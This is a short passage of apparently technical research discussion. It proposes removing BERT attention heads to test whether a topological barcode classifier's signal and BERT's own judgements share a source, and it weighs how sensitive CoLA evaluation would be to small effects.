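Noël's design could also be used to measure the barcode classifier's accuracy after a head is removed. Removing an early head changes the vectors that later layers receive, and so changes the later heads' barcodes. If the classifier fails on the altered BERT while BERT's own judgements stay accurate, the topological signal depends on the early head but the judgements do not. If both fail, the signal and the judgements probably have a common source.

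Small effects would be hard to detect on CoLA. In the influence-score experiment, removing the six heads for correctly detected attacks reduced correct answers by a net 207 out of 30,000, or 0.7%. The same share of CoLA's 1,043 public evaluation sentences is about seven, a difference that chance could easily produce. Measuring the change in BERT's log-odds for every sentence would be more sensitive.
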